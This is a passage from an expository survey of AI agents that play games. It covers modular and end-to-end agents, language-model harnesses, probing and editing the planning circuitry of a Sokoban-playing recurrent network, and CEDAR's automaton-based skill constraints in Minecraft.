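Both kinds of agent did badly. The most successful agents finished two of the 34 games, while people with no limit on actions finished 97%. Cradle finished none. It reached 4.56% of the milestones with GPT-4o as its language model and 6.59% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a separate network for locating objects on the screen. Claude got further on its own than inside this version of Cradle. The researchers found that the agents they tested often misread the games' unusual screens, which made them click in the wrong place even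 when their plans were good. In one hidden-object game, the version of Cradle with GPT-4o was especially prone to such errors, probably because the same network located objects poorly.

COAST adds three modules to Claude's computer control. One explores and collects clues, another matches clues to things seen earlier, and the third tries out the resulting ideas. For example, a newspaper in a boy's hand might later line a bird cage. In these games, people typically use an item about 250 steps after they first see it, so a player has to remember many details that seem useless at first.

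COAST finished two games, while Claude alone finished none. COAST also reached up to 2.78 percentage points more milestones. In a smaller test on five games, COAST reached 42.4% of milestones with only its exploring module, 57.9% when it could also try out ideas, and 65.6% with all three modules.

Another test helps separate planning from perception. When given the correct list of subtasks for a Sherlock Holmes game, Claude completed every milestone in 758 actions, compared with one milestone in 1,000 actions without the list. In an escape room that depends on recognising complex patterns, it failed to reach the first milestone even with the list. Better planning modules can help with the planning failure but not the perception failure. The models are from early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the difference between the two failures still matters for design.

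### What a skill library can take to a new game

A skill library depends even more on its game. LuckyMera's skills work on any NetHack level, because NetHack's rules and commands stay the same. Moving the agent to Minecraft would require these changes:

| Part | In Minecraft |
|---|---|
| The loop that tests preconditions and runs the first suitable skill | Reusable as it is |
| Route search with A* | Reusable with a three-dimensional map and new movement costs |
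| The code that reads the game's state | Needs rewriting |
| Eat | Keeps its name and purpose, but needs new code for finding, selecting and eating food |
| Pray and Elbereth | No equivalent |
| The order of the priority list | Needs new decisions about what is urgent |

The general structure carries over, but nearly everything that interacts with the game has to change. Luo and colleagues make a similar point about goals expressed in words. "Gather wood" makes sense in many games, but the agent still has to recognise a tree, find out what can be done with it and use the right controls. A modular agent and a large network face a similar limit, but with the modular agent the programmer can see exactly which parts need replacing. If only a few parts of the game change, the rest of the agent can stay the same, as when Najar retrained two skills for the second half of a boss fight.

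Language models now do much of the rewriting. *From Watching to Playing* (2026) describes PlaySmith, a harness in which a model that processes images and text turns recordings of a game into code. The code tracks objects, predicts what each action will do and searches for a good sequence of actions. The finished program plays without calling the model. Across eight games, it played better than the same model choosing each action directly.

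The code that reads the screen is often the hardest part to rewrite. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) tested this on 16 games. GPT-5.6 Luna's perception code scored 0.793 when the model could look at a game before writing its program, and 0.463 when it had only the rules and a specification of what the code should report.

An agent can also write a program quickly without knowing whether it works. In *Compiled Agency* (2026), coding agents wrote players for a dungeon game, StarCraft II and Civilization. In the dungeon game, scores rose steeply in the first quarter of a session and then flattened. GPT-6 Astra wrote a StarCraft II program that scored 16 out of 16 after 12 minutes, but kept changing it and submitted a version that scored 12. In five of six Civilization sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol never tested its final program in a fresh, full-length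 game.

### General language models and the help they receive

A general language model has knowledge of many games but may not be able to use their controls. DeepMind tested ordinary Gemini models in SIMA 2's ten training environments, after considerable work on the prompts. Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of tasks and Pro in 7.0%. DeepMind concluded that models need special training to act in such environments. GPT-6 Astra's long Minecraft run in 2026, played from the screen, suggests that newer general models have less need for this training.

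The Pokémon runs of 2025 avoided part of the problem by giving the model more information than the screen shows. *SIMA 2* contrasts its own interface with David Hershey's Pokémon agent, which received information from inside the game. This help doesn't carry over to other games, because code that reads Pokémon's memory won't work in a game that stores its data differently.

Knowing the rules doesn't guarantee good play either. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra lost all eight games it played from screenshots in November 2026, despite having access to the game's wiki. Eight losses are compatible with a true win rate of up to about 31%. Using a text interface supplied by the researchers, Astra typically took 13.7 seconds per decision. At that speed, the 750 or so decisions in a typical winning game would take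 almost three hours. A small network trained only on this game needs about 20 seconds of computing time for the same number of decisions.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests agents in games with unknown rules. Luo and colleagues describe the games as unfamiliar and without instructions in words. The player has to discover how each game works, infer the goal and decide what to do. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have both been evaluated on it.

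A harness can easily spoil such a test. If it offers a skill called "push the block", the model learns from the name that blocks exist and that pushing them is useful. A notebook or a program for comparing images reveals much less about the game.

*Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) measured how much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the rules. A model called Luna passed 11.3% of small games with unfamiliar interfaces, and 16.2% when it had a rulebook that explained the controls and the effects of each action.

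Training on other games seems to help an agent learn a new game's rules more than it helps the agent guess them beforehand. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) trained networks to predict the next image in up to 20 games, then tested them on five others. Before any training on the new games, no network predicted more than 3% of the images exactly. After training on 1,000 steps of human play from those games, the networks that had seen more games got a smaller share of the changed cells wrong. That share fell from 35.2% to 31.5%, but stopped improving after eight games. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the researchers tested only five new games and had tuned their method on them.

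An agent can also write down its guesses about the rules as a program. Luo and colleagues describe Twin, which builds such a program, checks it against what has happened in the game so far and uses it to search for a way to win. When the rules are unknown, a move that earns nothing can still be worth making. For example, walking into a wall uses up a turn, but it shows whether walls are solid, which the agent needs to know to plan later moves.

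## Sokoban: finding a plan inside a single network

Twin records its guesses about a game's rules in a program that a person can read. An end-to-end policy stores what it has learned as numbers, and its key presses alone don't show whether it planned them or just reacted to each position. Researchers have studied this question in unusual detail for one network that plays Sokoban.

Sokoban is the box-pushing puzzle that AutoAscend solves in NetHack with a hand-written routine. The player moves around a small grid and must push every box onto a target. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck there and the level becomes unsolvable. It therefore helps to plan a route for each box before pushing any of them.

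### A network that improves with time to think

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DRC by reinforcement learning on 900,000 four-box levels. DRC has no planning module, search program or built-in model of the rules. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of unseen levels at the basic difficulty. I2A, a network designed to simulate future moves, solved 84%.

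DRC's memory has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers, called activations, for every square. A layer updates a square's activations using mainly information from that square and its neighbours, so detailed information spreads across the board gradually. The network runs its three layers three times before every move, and each run is called a *tick*. The memory carries over from one move to the next.

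Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. In one test, they held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level to see whether the network could use the extra time. DRC then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler LSTM without a board-shaped memory did not improve. The improvement suggests planning but doesn't prove it, because a network might also need a few steps to fill its memory with useful facts about the board.

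A separate search program still helped on the hardest levels. A larger DRC solved 80% of them in less than 48 minutes of computing, while a tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% in ten hours.

### Reading future moves from the activations

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC and looked for a plan in its memory. For every square, they asked from which direction the player would next step onto it, and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. Each question has five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never), and the correct one is known only when the game is over.

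A *probe* is a small classifier that tries to read such an answer from the activations. It gives every possible answer k a score and picks the highest:

score(k) = wₖ · g

Here g is the list of 32 activations for one square in one layer, and wₖ is the list of 32 weights the probe has learned for answer k. The dot means multiply the matching numbers and add the results. For example, if there were only two activations, g = (3, 1), the weights (1, 0) for "up" would give a score of 3 and the weights (0, 1) for "never" a score of 1, so the probe would answer "up". The full probe has 5 × 32 = 160 weights, far too few for the probe to solve Sokoban by itself.

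These probes did much better than probes given only the board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to a probe's input hardly helped, which means the network stores each square's future at that square. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another DRC and found that a probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

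### The plan takes shape before the first push

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network first formed an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one because the first was blocked. The network also used extra time to improve its plan. When the researchers held the player still for five steps, or 15 ticks, the probes' predictions became steadily more accurate.

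This also explains why the player sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues measured the plan during these loops with the F1 score, which falls with both missed and false predictions. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at matching times in other games. Forcing the player to wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early loops. The network had apparently learned in training to walk in circles to gain time for computation.

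### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

A probe shows that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used probes to find features in a language model related to the animal the model was going to name. But changing those features didn't have the effect that planning would require, so the paper concluded that planning was unlikely in that case.

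Bush and colleagues therefore edited DRC's plan while it played. They built levels with a short route and a long one, which the network would normally solve by the short route. On the squares of the short route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations. On one square at the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that leads along it:

g′ = g + wₖ

An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The control edits were similar in size but used the weights of untrained, random probes.

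| Layer edited | Player takes the long route | Same, random edit | Box takes the long route | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edit marked only one step of the long route, so the network had to work out the rest. This is strong evidence that the stored routes guide behaviour. However, the 200 test levels of each type were rotated and mirrored versions of 25 designs, so they were less varied than their number suggests.

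Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, trying to change single moves at arbitrary moments in ordinary difficult levels. Edits to a box's direction worked 49.3% of the time on average, or 82.5% if they counted any of the three alternative directions that didn't obviously trap the box. Edits to the player's direction worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% by the looser measure. In most cases, the network returned to a better plan once the editing stopped. The plan seems to consist mainly of the boxes' routes, and the player's steps mostly follow from them.

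### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went on to study how the network constructs these routes. They worked with *channels*, each of which is one of a layer's 32 numbers taken over the whole board. Three layers make 96 channels, and 59 of these turned out to hold routes. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a route in four steps:

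1. *Start.* The part of the network that reads the board raises the values next to boxes and targets.
2. *Extend.* Learned weights copy a high value to the next square in the same direction. Weaker weights allow the route to turn.
3. *Prune.* Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. *Choose.* Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

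Erasing the information that the 59 route channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Directly editing the player's channels redirected the agent 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% when using the earlier probe, which partly relied on channels that only correlated with the plan.

The researchers also used their understanding of the mechanism to predict behaviour that ordinary games would not reveal. DRC usually takes the shorter of two routes, but if it builds routes square by square and follows the first to connect, length itself should not matter. When Taufeeque and colleagues loaded two nearly finished routes into the network's memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each missing two squares, the network chose the longer one.

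On long zigzag levels, the values faded before a route was complete, and the network failed on boards larger than 15 by 15. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let it solve boards of up to 25 by 25. Larger factors could make the plan chaotic.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this search. Bush and colleagues think it strongly resembles a search from both ends at once. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that DRC did not generate several plans and compare their values, because they could find no such values. Their later study found that activation strength plays a similar role to these values when there are competing routes.

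### What it cost to find out

DRC has about 1.29 million weights. In their talk *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues compare it with GPT-2 small, an early language model nearly a hundred times larger. TaskFrame's planner for Minecraft is about 7,000 times larger than DRC. DRC's layout also made it easier to reverse-engineer, since researchers knew where to look for information about a given square.

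Even so, the researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels after inspecting them all by hand. They also can't explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the chosen route. Four more copies of DRC, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kind of mechanism, but a network of another design might not. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) found that Sokoban agents with a memory do best with two to four layers, while agents without one benefit from more. Without a memory, a network can't carry a half-finished plan to the next move.

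AI agents may reduce the human effort such studies require. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of language-model agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans. Du and Chung had divided the work by Bush and colleagues into 11 findings, and the agents rediscovered 75.8% of them without human help during the runs. The agents did better at probing than at interventions, and they missed that the network plans from both ends. The published paper might have been in the models' training data, but this is unlikely to explain the whole result, because other research systems built on the same models recovered only 6–19% of the findings.

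The agents still needed people to choose a good question. One of the original researchers rated the agents' 24 proposals for work beyond the paper and gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5.

### What a log of skills explains

A modular agent provides some of this information without extra analysis. Its log can record exactly which part had control at each moment, such as "explore, fight, eat". A priority list such as LuckyMera's also shows why each part was chosen.

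The log can't be used to explain behavior below the level of the skill. When skills are trained, as in MaestroMotif, finding out why the hero stepped left instead of striking requires probes and interventions, as it does with DRC. This may be easier for a skill than for a whole policy, because a skill has a narrower job.

A language model used as the controller can write a reason next to each choice, such as "health is low, so I will pray", but that reason is another output of the model, not a record of what caused the choice. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) studies a related gap in language-model agents, between the value a model represents internally and the policy it follows.

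A person can test a model's stated reason the way Bush and colleagues tested DRC's plan, by changing the supposed cause. Suppose the model chooses "pray" in 18 of 20 runs from the same prompt and gives the hero's low health as the reason. If it still chooses "pray" in 18 runs after someone sets the hero's health to full, low health was probably not the reason. If the number drops to 2, health mattered, although other facts may have mattered too. In the combat game that Nair and Karim studied, the model picked "Surround" most of the time whatever the opponent did, so an explanation that cited the opponent's behaviour would have deserved little trust.

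### CEDAR: skills that a program can check

Some questions about a skill can be answered exactly if the skill is represented in a suitable form. *CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) represents Minecraft skills as *finite automata*. An automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them when an event occurs, such as "mine diamond ore" or "night falls". It accepts a sequence of events if the sequence ends in a state marked as accepting.

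CEDAR also turns instructions such as "sleep at night" into automata. A simplified version has three states: day, night and broken. Nightfall leads from day to night, and sleeping leads back to day. Mining at night leads to broken, which has no way out and is not accepting. To combine this rule with a mining skill, CEDAR runs both automata side by side and accepts only what both accept:

L(A ∩ C) = L(A) ∩ L(C)

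A is the skill, C is the constraint, and L is the set of event sequences that an automaton accepts. If night falls while the agent is looking for diamonds, every accepted sequence has it sleep before mining more. The real diamond skill has seven states and the real sleep rule has nine. Combining them could have produced 63 states, but only 17 were reachable, few enough for a person to inspect.

CEDAR learns its automata by asking a language model whether sample sequences fit the instruction. It then runs each automaton in the game and uses failures as corrections. A person can also supply corrections for constraints, and one of the researchers provided eight for "sleep at night".

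CEDAR found a diamond and kept the rule in all five trials. According to Chen and colleagues, Voyager's free-form programs never did both, even with an added check for sleeping at night. The check ran only after a program had returned control, so a long mining program could continue into the night. But the reported figures for this version can't all be correct. If it found a diamond in four of five trials and kept the rule in two, it must have done both in at least one. This inconsistency weakens a comparison that was already small.

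The guarantee covers only the learned automata. The combined skill accepts nothing that either part rejects, but neither part is guaranteed to match what the user meant. If the instruction asks for three cobblestones and the system has no event for having three, the automaton may silently drop that condition and still report success. An automaton also can't count without limit or ensure that the game lets the agent finish. An agent that has lost its bed, for example, may have no permitted way to continue. Chen and colleagues state that their learned constraints are not certified safety specifications.

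### Which questions have answers, and at what price

| Question | Written rules or automata | Language model choosing skills | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which skill was running? | Read the log | Read the log | No separate skills to name |
| Why did the agent choose it? | Read the conditions | Change the facts and repeat the choice | Probe the plan, then edit it |
| Why this key press? | Read the skill's code, or probe a neural skill | Same | Probe and edit the activations |
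| Can the agent break a given rule? | Check an automaton, for the events it records | Test many games | Test many games |

Reading a log takes almost no effort once the agent has skills. Testing a language model's reasons takes repeated model calls, and the prayer example used 40 for a single choice. Checking automata requires a programmer to define the events first, and CEDAR's Minecraft vocabulary has 1,429 symbols. Learning the automata also takes more model calls at the beginning. CEDAR needed 18 to obtain its first wood logs, against 4 for Voyager. Reusing skills later made up for this, and CEDAR reached diamonds after 37 calls, against Voyager's 75.

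Examining the inside of a single network takes the most work, but it can reveal things that no log records, such as which route the agent considered and dropped. Someone who only needs to keep an agent from breaking a rule may not need that information. Chen and colleagues suggest that a learned constraint could also act as a shield around another kind of controller, though they have not tested this. Such a shield could block mining at night even if no one knew what led the network to output that action.
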